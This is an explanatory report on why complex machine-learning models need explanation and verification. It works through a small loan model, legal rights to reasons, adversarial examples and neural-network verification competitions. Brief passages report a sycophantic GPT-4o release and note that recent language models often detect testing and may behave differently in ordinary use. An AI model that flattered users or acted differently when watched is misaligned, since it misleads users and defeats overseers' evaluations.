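# Why complex machine learning models need explanation and verification, and how explanation methods differ in their access to the model

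## Base models, explanations and the three kinds of access

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways for people to understand what machine learning models do and why. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the abbreviation to 2004 and the underlying idea to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed AI systems that would reason in a formal language people could follow. Most of today's models instead learn from examples and store what they learn as numbers. Methods for explaining these models differ in how much access they need, which determines who can use them. Some require only the ability to submit inputs and collect outputs, while others require access to the numbers inside the model.

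### A model small enough to check by hand

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers. A designer chooses the function's form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. The base model is the trained model whose outputs somebody wants to explain.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, on its past loans. Write *i* for an applicant's income and *d* for the applicant's debt, both in units of 10,000 dollars. The model computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

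h₁ = max(0, i − d)

h₂ = max(0, 2d − i)

s = 1.5h₁ − h₂

The bank approves the loan if *s* is above zero. An applicant who earns 40,000 dollars and owes 30,000 has i = 4 and d = 3. These values give h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2 and s = −0.5, so the bank refuses the loan.

The six multipliers in these formulas (1 and −1, then −1 and 2, then 1.5 and −1) are the model's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they are the same for every applicant. The intermediate numbers h₁ and h₂ are activations, which change with each input. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input, activation or parameter changes slightly. For the refused applicant, the gradient of the score is 2.5 with respect to income and −3.5 with respect to debt, so an extra 1,000 dollars of income would raise the score by 0.25. For an applicant who earns 80,000 dollars and owes 20,000, h₂ is zero and stays zero under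 small changes, so the gradients are 1.5 and −1.5.

A person with query access, or black-box access, can only submit applications and see the outputs. A person with internal access, or white-box access, can read parameters, activations or gradients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, makes a similar distinction between behavioural study, which uses pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set, and mechanistic study, which examines the activations and the parameters that produce them.

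### Why parameters do not read as reasons

Because the model has only six parameters, internal access is nearly enough to explain it. Simple algebra shows that it approves exactly those applicants whose income exceeds 1.4 times their debt.

Nobody can do that algebra for a large network. Image classifiers can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity* (2023) describes such networks as "unfathomable, even though each weight is known". That study used about the simplest visual task available, estimating the radius of a disk in an image, and mathematically derived a full set of weights that matched the learned ones. Even this was harder than expected. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) compares a network's code with its trained weights. Students can understand the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network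 that can learn to recognise objects, but after training, the knowledge about those objects is stored in millions of weights.

Large neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size and partly because their terms interact. A sum of a million independent terms would be tedious to read, but each term would mean something by itself. In the loan model, the effect of a dollar of debt depends on income, because h₂ switches off when income is more than twice the debt. Large networks stack many layers of such switches. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks in which each neuron (a unit that computes one activation, as h₁ does) connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. Barez and colleagues likewise report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that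 a person would see as unrelated. A one-word label for such a neuron would usually be wrong.

A single weight also has no fixed meaning, so any reasons a network has belong to the function that its weights compute together. If the bank doubled both multipliers that feed h₁ and halved the 1.5, three of the six parameters would change and every score would stay the same. *WeightBench* (2026) lists such parameter symmetries, where different sets of weights represent the same function, among the basic properties of networks. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, using data with known relationships built in. They then reordered the hidden units in two networks of 105 weights and flipped the signs of half of those units, which changed every weight but not the function. GPT-6 Astra,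 a language model from OpenAI, read the same relationships from the scrambled weights at nearly the same strengths (2.44 against 2.35 before, and 1.71 against 1.72).

That experiment also qualifies the claim that weights are unreadable. People cannot read them, but language models have started to make progress with small networks. Without any tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 of Liu and Yang's runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one run of three. Success also depends on the question. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication study, recounts the experiments by Takehi and colleagues that began this line of work. In those experiments, Astra named the shape that each of three image-generating networks draws, using only the network's 23,824 raw weights. But in four attempts, it could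 not tell from weights alone which of two versions of a 270-million-parameter language model was sycophantic, or prone to flattering its users. It succeeded on all three pairs once it could see attention patterns, a kind of activation, on prompts of its own.

A model can work out considerably more about a network when it is allowed to write and run analysis programs. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra this permission and set it 1,461 problems on small networks. It solved all 448 whose answer followed from the weights alone. The weights determine a network's output for any input, but not which inputs it will receive, and 228 of Astra's 243 failures were on networks with learned weights where the answer also depended on real data that Astra could not see.

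### What an explanation contains

An explanation method is a procedure for describing why the base model gave an output, or how it behaves in general. A local explanation concerns one output and answers a question such as Schwalbe and Finzel's "Why was this example classified as a car?" The statement that the refused applicant needed a little over 2,000 dollars more income is also local. A global explanation, such as the rule about 1.4 times the debt, concerns the model as a whole.

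Many local explanations are attributions, which score each input feature for its contribution to the output. In an image, every pixel can count as a feature, and researchers overlay the scores on the image as a heat map, called a saliency map. One common method propagates gradients back from the output to the pixels to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each one. Barez and colleagues point out that the resulting map highlights influential regions but does not show how the network represents those pixels and uses them from layer to layer.

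A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the base model, either everywhere or near one input. It is useful when it is interpretable, meaning simple enough in form for a person to follow its computation directly. The 1.4 rule would be an excellent surrogate for the loan model because it reproduces every decision, though not the scores. An analyst who looked only at applicants earning about 40,000 dollars might settle on a different rule, which refuses anyone who owes 30,000 or more. That rule is right about the refused applicant but wrong about an applicant who earns 100,000 and owes 30,000, whom the model approves with a score of 10.5.

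The debt rule lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the base model computes. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, so a loan officer might find the debt rule sensible even though it misdescribes the model.

### Explaining a model and verifying it

*A generalizable saliency map-based interpretation of model outcome* (Thakur and Fischmeister, 2020) describes a growing need for "explainable and verifiable" AI. An explanation gives the reason for an output, while verification shows that a model or an output has a stated property, either by proof or by a check that does not rely on trusting the model.

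Suppose a regulator requires that extra income never turn an approval into a refusal. We can prove in two lines that the loan model meets this requirement. More income never lowers h₁, which the score adds, and never raises h₂, which the score subtracts, so the score never falls. This proof covers every possible applicant. An explanation of one refusal could not do that, and neither could a million queries, which might find a violation but could not rule one out among untested applicants. However, the proof does not tell an applicant who earns 40,000 dollars why the bank refused the loan.

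Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani build a similar separation into their benchmark. A "read" task is to find some property of a network, such as its largest possible output. A "verify" task is to decide whether a claim holds, for instance that two networks agree on all inputs in a given range. When the task requires evidence, the answer must include a certificate that the grader can check if the claim is true, such as an upper bound on how far the two outputs differ, or a counterexample if it is false, such as an input on which the networks disagree.

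Explanation and verification are not always treated separately. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, defines verification as assessing whether a system meets its specification, and places interpretability, the study of why the system behaves as it does, under the same heading. This makes some sense, because knowing how a system works can be evidence that it has a particular property. Such evidence is weaker than proof, but proof is scarce. According to the same report, current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Verification also covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, whereas an explanation can reveal a fault that nobody anticipated.

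### The classification of 2020

Thakur and Fischmeister, two computer engineers at the University of Waterloo, wanted to explain the outputs of image classifiers. They used three common networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception V3) as their base models and published the work at the January 2021 International Conference on Pattern Recognition. They sort earlier explanation methods by how each one accesses the base model.

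They write that most methods fall into one of three categories, but they number only two. The first is the third-party explainer, "a separate model for explaining the outcomes of the base model". The second covers methods that justify the base model's output "using techniques such as input perturbation and network parameters". Input perturbation means changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Perturbation and parameters are presumably meant as separate categories, although the wording does not settle it. This report treats them separately from here on because the model's owner has to grant only query access for perturbation but internal access for reading parameters.

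Thakur and Fischmeister are mainly concerned with how much access a method needs to the model. They call a method intrusive if it needs the network's parameters and gradients, and they consider this a limitation. Some intrusive methods also work only on networks with a particular architecture. Thakur and Fischmeister propose a non-intrusive method that computes a saliency map from inputs and outputs alone. Their motive, as stated on their conference poster, is that models become less interpretable as they become more complex, while medicine and self-driving cars come to depend on their outputs.

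A bank that rents a credit model from a vendor may receive its scores without ever seeing its weights, and Barez and colleagues confirm that activations are often unavailable when a model runs as a black box. Schwalbe and Finzel use the term "portability" to describe whether a method requires the model's internals. Portability does not match the 2020 categories exactly, because a third-party explainer may learn from outputs alone or from internal signals too, and some methods fit more than one category.

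To explain the applicant's refusal with a third-party explainer, the bank could collect old applications and the reasons loan officers wrote down, and train a second model on them. Given the new application and its refusal, the second model might produce the sentence "debt is too high for this income". Thakur and Fischmeister object that such explainers need large collections of explanations written by people. The explanation may also be unfaithful to the first model, because the second model learned from what officers wrote and not from h₁ and h₂.

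A perturbation method would resubmit the application with changes. Reducing debt by 10,000 dollars raises the score from −0.5 to 3, while adding 10,000 dollars of income raises it to 2, so debt affects the score more in this case. If the vendor returned only decisions, the two changes would look the same, since each turns the refusal into an approval.

A method with access to the parameters and activations could compute the gradients, −3.5 for debt and 2.5 for income, without resubmitting anything. It could also show how the refusal arose, with h₁ adding 1.5 to the score and h₂, which is active only when debt exceeds half of income, subtracting 2. The gradients and the perturbations agree exactly for changes of 10,000 dollars but may differ for larger ones. If the applicant cleared the whole debt, the gradient would predict a score of 10, but the model would return 6, because h₂ reaches zero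 along the way and stays there as the debt falls further.

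## The case that complex models must be explained

Thakur and Fischmeister cite three failures of image classifiers as evidence that complex models are unpredictable. They conclude that critical systems, where people demand explanation and verification, cannot rely on such models.

A stronger case is that a bank loses four abilities when it replaces the six-parameter loan model with a large network. With the small model, the bank can spot a bad rule before anyone applies, tell a refused applicant what counted against her, trace a wrong decision to its source, and notice when the model has found a pattern that the loan officers missed. Nobody can do these things by inspecting millions of parameters. Yet the bank would adopt the network because it is more accurate, and would probably let it make more decisions. So the bank becomes less able to check the model just as the model's mistakes matter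 more, and explanation methods are meant to restore some of that ability. Each of the four abilities gives a separate argument for explanation, and the evidence for these arguments is uneven.

### Faults that accuracy scores hide

A model's accuracy is the share of correct outputs on examples that its builders held back from training. Those examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, so a pattern found only in that collection helps the model on both sets.

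*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) demonstrates the problem with a classifier trained to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from an old newsgroup collection in which headers and authors' names often indicate the topic. The classifier was right on 94.0% of the held-back messages, while a second version, trained after many of these clues were removed, was right on 88.6%. On 819 web pages of each kind gathered elsewhere, the first version scored 57.3%, little better than guessing, and the second scored 69.0%. Anyone who chose by test accuracy would have picked the worse model. Studying the errors may not help either. The paper cites an earlier experiment whose participants looked at many mistakes on this collection without noticing the problem.

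The husky classifier, the first of Thakur and Fischmeister's three failures, comes from the same work. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to see whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. It had associated snow with wolves, not with huskies as Thakur and Fischmeister suggest when they write that a bias in the data made it mistake snow for a husky.

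Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw a model's predictions for ten photographs of huskies and wolves. The model got eight right, but it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that marks the parts of an input that most influence the model's output. Afterwards, only 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned the snow. The shift is large, but the study had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, and a model's reliance on snow is unusually easy to show in a picture.

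Nobody planted the second failure. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, examined ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. This collection of labelled photographs was then the standard test for image classifiers. They altered each photograph in small steps, using gradients to find the changes that most increased the model's error. A photograph that the model still classified correctly after ten steps counted as a prototype, a typical example of the class as the model had learned it, while one that it got wrong after a single step counted as a criticism, an example that fits the class badly.

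About 53% of the training photographs for the class "basketball" included at least one Black person, and 55% included at least one white person. The figures were 78% and 44% among the prototypes that Stock and Cisse inspected, and about 20% and 90% among the criticisms. Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was skin colour. The model labelled every picture with a Black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels. Stock and Cisse also found that the model often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red "ping-pong ball", and street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light".

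There is good evidence that the model is biased, but the exact nature of the bias is less certain. Photographs that were found rather than made for the test can differ in more than skin colour. The explanation of one basketball picture is also ambiguous, because Stock and Cisse's text lists the jersey and the player's skin colour as the most important regions, while their caption lists the writing on the jersey and then the ball. The overall error rate did not reveal the bias. It also overstated the model's weaknesses, since it fell from 22.69% to 9.47% when Stock and Cisse accepted as correct every label that at least four of five crowd workers found relevant to the picture.

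Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) caused the third failure deliberately. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, they made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier, Inception V3, labelled as a rifle, a target they had picked at random. Using the classifier's gradients, they adjusted the colours on the turtle's surface to raise the average probability of "rifle" over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. Of 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong class and 2 as a turtle. It classified an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time.

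The turtle shows that a classifier with high accuracy on ordinary photographs can still be fooled by an adversary, but it is weak evidence that models need explanation. No explanation method revealed the weakness, and the owner would have needed verification, rather than an explanation of one photograph, to learn how many other objects could fool the classifier. An explanation may even make such an error more convincing. Stock and Cisse gave crowd workers manipulated images along with the model's wrong labels. The workers agreed with 22.01% of the labels when they saw the whole image, and with 30.80% when they saw only the eight regions that LIME ranked highest. Stock and Cisse consider this a benefit because the predictions became more understandable, but it is a drawback for an owner who wants people to catch errors.

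Image classifiers have changed a great deal since these three cases, but good scores still don't guarantee good behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its language model GPT-4o that made it markedly sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that its standard evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good, and that its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. This supports the premise that a model can score well despite a serious fault, but people found the fault by using the model and reading its answers, without an explanation of its workings.

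### Reasons for the people affected

Even a very accurate model is sometimes wrong, and a rejected applicant cannot show that it was wrong about her unless she knows what the decision was based on. She may want this information to correct a false entry, change something before applying again or contest the outcome, and she cannot get it from the model's accuracy on other applicants. Several laws give such applicants a right to reasons, but they differ in what those reasons must contain.

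The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in a non-binding recital.

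An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

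For the loan model, disclosing the six parameters would not satisfy the court, but the explanation "with a little over 2,000 dollars more income, the bank would have approved the loan" might. A company can produce that explanation with query access alone. However, the explanation must describe what the company actually did, so sounding reasonable is not enough. The court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court in charge, which then decides how much the person may see. An official may therefore see more of a model than the applicant does.

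In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not just say that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. Lenders typically list up to four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. The rule makes no exception for complex models, but it does not require the lender to disclose the model.

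The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This suits a traditional scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. The loan model has no separate points for debt, but a lender could approximate the method by replacing the applicant's figures with the average ones, one at a time. Suppose the average applicant earns 80,000 dollars and owes 20,000. If the applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 30,000 had the average debt, her score would rise from −0.5 to 3. If she had the average income instead, it would rise to 7.5. Income is then the principal reason for the refusal, even though 10,000 dollars of debt affects her score more than 10,000 dollars of income. Both findings are true of the model, but the applicant would take different advice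 from each. The lender can calculate both with only query access, if the vendor returns scores as well as decisions.

French law comes closer to requiring internal access. Since 2016, citizens subject to an algorithmic decision by a public body can request the parameters of the processing and, where appropriate, the weighting of those parameters in their own case. A public body that allocates places with a points system could provide this information directly. For a large neural network, a list of weights would satisfy the wording of the law without helping the citizen understand the decision.

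Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right against deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so the right can also apply when an employee makes the final decision. A deployer can describe the system's role from its own procedures, but the main elements of the decision are harder to state if a vendor's score determined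 it.

It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) gives that date for most of its rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the digital omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act but did not amend Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that obligations the omnibus does not address keep their original dates. But the omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. These sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but it is unsettled whether any system counts as high-risk for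 its purposes before December 2027.

Another provision of the omnibus may matter more in the long run. The Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private bank that keeps its credit model unchanged might therefore never have to explain a decision under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated refusals.

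### Who is responsible, and what deployers understand

An explanation can also help to establish who caused a wrong decision. Suppose the bank refused the applicant only because a clerk entered her debt as 30,000 dollars instead of 20,000. Alternatively, the vendor might have trained the model on unfair past refusals, or the bank might have set the approval threshold too high. She would receive the same letter in each case. An explanation that singles out debt would lead her to the clerk's error, but an investigator would also need records of the training data and the bank's settings to tell a badly trained model from a badly chosen threshold.

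The Austrian case shows how responsibility can be split between companies. The phone operator based its refusal on an assessment by another company, which treated its method as a trade secret, so the operator could truthfully say that it did not know the reason.

Many British financial firms say they only partly understand the AI they use. In a 2024 survey by their regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of responding firms already used AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46% reported a partial understanding. The regulators attributed this largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves. Third parties supplied about a third of the uses firms reported. If anything, these figures probably overstate firms' understanding, because firms assessed themselves and nobody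 tested whether those claiming complete understanding could explain a particular output.

The survey suggests that much of the problem is a lack of access, which a contract could partly fix, for example by requiring the vendor to give reasons with each score. Lawmakers can also assign responsibility without requiring an explanation, by making the bank liable for its model's decisions. Such a rule would compensate the applicant and give the bank a motive to investigate, but it would not help the bank identify what to repair.

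### Learning from the model

A model that outperforms people may have found something they do not know, and an explanation could pass it on. Chess is a good test because players can check what they have learned. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that human games did not contain. They gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. All four found AlphaZero's preferred moves more often after studying its solutions to similar positions.

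Four players are a small sample, but the result shows that at least some of a network's knowledge can be taught to experts. The method required internal access because the concepts came from the network's activations. Outside games, what a person learns about the world from a model is a hypothesis that still needs testing against real-world evidence. The husky classifier, for example, had also found a pattern that predicted the labels, but a biologist who learned from it would have learned something false about wolves.

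### Complexity or stakes?

The case for explaining a model's decisions rests on their stakes, and complexity makes the explanation harder to give. A network that sorts holiday photographs may have hundreds of millions of parameters, but few people would object if nobody could explain its choices. An applicant who is refused credit wants reasons, whether the refusal came from a network, a scorecard or a loan officer. The American duty to give reasons for refusing credit dates from the 1970s, long before lenders had deep networks.

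The argument from responsibility likewise depends mainly on the stakes and on how many parties share in the decision. If a vendor keeps a six-parameter formula secret, the bank that rents it will understand it no better than a neural network. The argument from learning, by contrast, can apply even when nothing is at stake, as in a game of chess, but it requires the model to contain something that people cannot easily see for themselves.

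Hidden faults can arise even in simple models, because they come from the data. The husky classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, although it used features from a neural network. Complexity changes how people can find the fault. In a simple model that scores individual words, an analyst could read the list of scores and see that an author's name counts as evidence of atheism. In a large network, she needs an explanation method or a test designed to expose that particular fault, and she can design the test only if she already suspects what is wrong. The case for explanation is therefore strongest for models that nobody can read, whose errors do serious harm and whose test data may share the flaws of their training data.

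## The case for testing, proof or simpler models instead

A bank that cannot understand its credit model could test the model more thoroughly, prove that it has certain properties, or replace it with a formula that people can follow. Each option has defenders who would rather spend the effort there than on explanation methods.

### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for testing in 2019, writing about medicine. He argues that people expect experts to give reasons because they think of fields like structural engineering, where engineers know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will hold. Doctors rarely know the causes that well. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. When London wrote, they had given lithium for mood disorders for half a century, and its mechanism was still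 uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that the drug helped.

Medical explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers who expected vitamins to prevent lung cancer gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk. They stopped the trial early because more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that a plausible account of how something works is weaker evidence than a trial of whether it works. If an opaque model detects a disease more accurately than a simple one, some patients will die if the simple one is chosen. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show a benefit that makes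 up for the loss.

London would still restrict how hospitals use such models. Regulators would approve a model for one specific decision, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would test it on several data sets, find out when it becomes inaccurate, compare it with standard care in a trial on new patients, and keep auditing it after deployment.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, but started from doubts about explanation methods. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument. Explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but a doctor with one patient usually cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition. For example, a heat map may highlight a kidney without showing that the model recognised a kidney.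 Ghassemi and colleagues would rather protect individual patients through thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

The newsgroup classifier from the previous section supports this view, since a test on web pages from elsewhere exposed its fault without any explanation of the model. But somebody had to suspect a problem and collect those pages, and few developers of medical models do the equivalent. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* found that only a few of the studies it covered had tested their models on data from many institutions.

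Even a careful test covers only the cases that somebody tried. Suppose a model makes no errors on *n* randomly chosen cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/n. So after 3,000 cases without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about once in a thousand cases. That may be enough for sorting photographs, but aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run a model for three billion hours before certifying it. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, whereas an adversary searches for exceptions, as the makers of the turtle did. Recent language models often detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

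Cinà and colleagues agree that models need rigorous trials but argue that explanations can be used alongside them. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat later. An explanation that exposes a medically implausible model before the trial saves money and spares the participants. Cinà and colleagues also object to the comparison with drugs. They note that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need to know something about how a machine works to control its failures. And if doctors don't know why a treatment works, they should try to find out rather than accept the same ignorance about new tools. The argument for screening models before a trial is the stronger one, since the trial itself cannot do that.

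*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that the "lethal prejudice" may be preferring accuracy to interpretability, rather than the reverse. A model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors interpret and use its outputs well, so a more accurate model that doctors misread or ignore may do less good than a weaker one they understand. Testing this requires experiments on how doctors behave with and without explanations. Blackman's 2025 review of the arguments on both sides finds a compelling case against opaque models that act autonomously in medicine, but not against every medical model that lacks an explanation.

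### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification avoids the problem of untested cases by proving that a property holds for every input in a given set. Researchers most often study local robustness. A classifier *f* is locally robust at an input *x* for a distance ε if it gives every input within ε of *x* the same class as *x*. Distance here usually means the largest change to any single feature. For a photograph, local robustness then means that no combination of pixel changes, each at most ε, can alter the label.

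The simplest way to prove this is to carry a range of values through the network in place of a single value. Consider a network with two inputs:

score = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

ReLU(z) means max(0, z), the same switch that the loan model uses, and a positive score means approval. For the input x₁ = 1.0, x₂ = 0.2 with ε = 0.1, x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and at most 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so subtracting 0.5 puts the score in [0.1, 0.5]. These few subtractions prove that the score is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

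These interval bounds are always valid but can be too wide to be useful. If the formula becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.4) over the same region, the first term lies in [0.6, 1.0] and the second in [0.5, 0.7]. The method therefore bounds the score only to [−0.1, 0.5], which doesn't establish its sign. But x₁ cancels out, so the score equals 0.4 − x₂, which is always between 0.1 and 0.3. The bounds are too wide because the method treats the two terms as if they vary independently. Better tools carry linear formulas in the inputs through the network, which preserves such cancellations.

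Linear formulas are exact only while each ReLU stays on, or stays off, across the whole region. When a unit could be on or off, the tool can split the problem into two cases and bound each one. With *k* such units there may be 2ᵏ cases, and a network can have many thousands of units.

No known method avoids this growth in general, because a small network can encode a hard logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when that clause fails and 0 when it holds. With one such unit per clause, and extra units that rule out values between 0 and 1, a network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for deciding exactly what any network can output would therefore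 solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

This applies to the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results of an annual competition for verification tools. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The largest was VGGNet16, one of the three image classifiers that Thakur and Fischmeister set out to explain. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Four tools solved all 100 problems built from 3-SAT puzzles, which had at most 100 variables.

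The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Several tools settled every problem about a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters, but those networks have only two inputs. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, the competition's winner settled 80% of the problems within the limit of 100 seconds each, after the proposers had removed the easiest ones. The competition's language task used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs covered only what the classifier did with those numbers. Today's leading language models are thousands of times larger than even VGGNet16.

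Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained in this way. One correctly classified 83.54% of test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, while ordinary classifiers exceed 95%. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier's answer was right and stayed the same for 66.04% of the photographs when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps on its scale of 0 to 255. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, accuracy was 57.19% and the proven share was 35.49%. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

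Proof is most useful when people can write down what they require of a model. The competition for verification tools has long included networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. One requirement is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, individual problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. A pilot may reasonably care more about these proofs than about an explanation of one piece of advice.

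Local robustness is a much weaker guarantee, because it means only that small changes to the input will not change the answer, which may still be wrong. If a tool proved the husky classifier robust around a photograph of a husky in snow, it would prove that the model keeps answering "wolf" for similar images. Ruling out that error by proof would require defining a husky in terms of pixels, and people use machine learning for such tasks because nobody can do that. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty for vehicles and aircraft. Safety standards assume that engineers write a program's rules and can compare them with a specification. When training produces the rules, engineers must also specify the data and the learning process. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues,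 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, lists specifiability, verifiability and explainability as separate challenges, and progress on one does not solve the others.

Verification tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. When a tool reports that a property fails, the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it. They have no comparable check when a tool reports that a property holds, although another tool may find a counterexample. They would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

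### Checking an answer without understanding its source

It doesn't matter what produced a proof if the proof can be checked. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was written largely by a language model. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. People can confirm that one of Vibecheck's counterexamples is valid without knowing why the language model wrote a given line of its code.

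On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The statement concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinants of large tables. The new proofs show that no such method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

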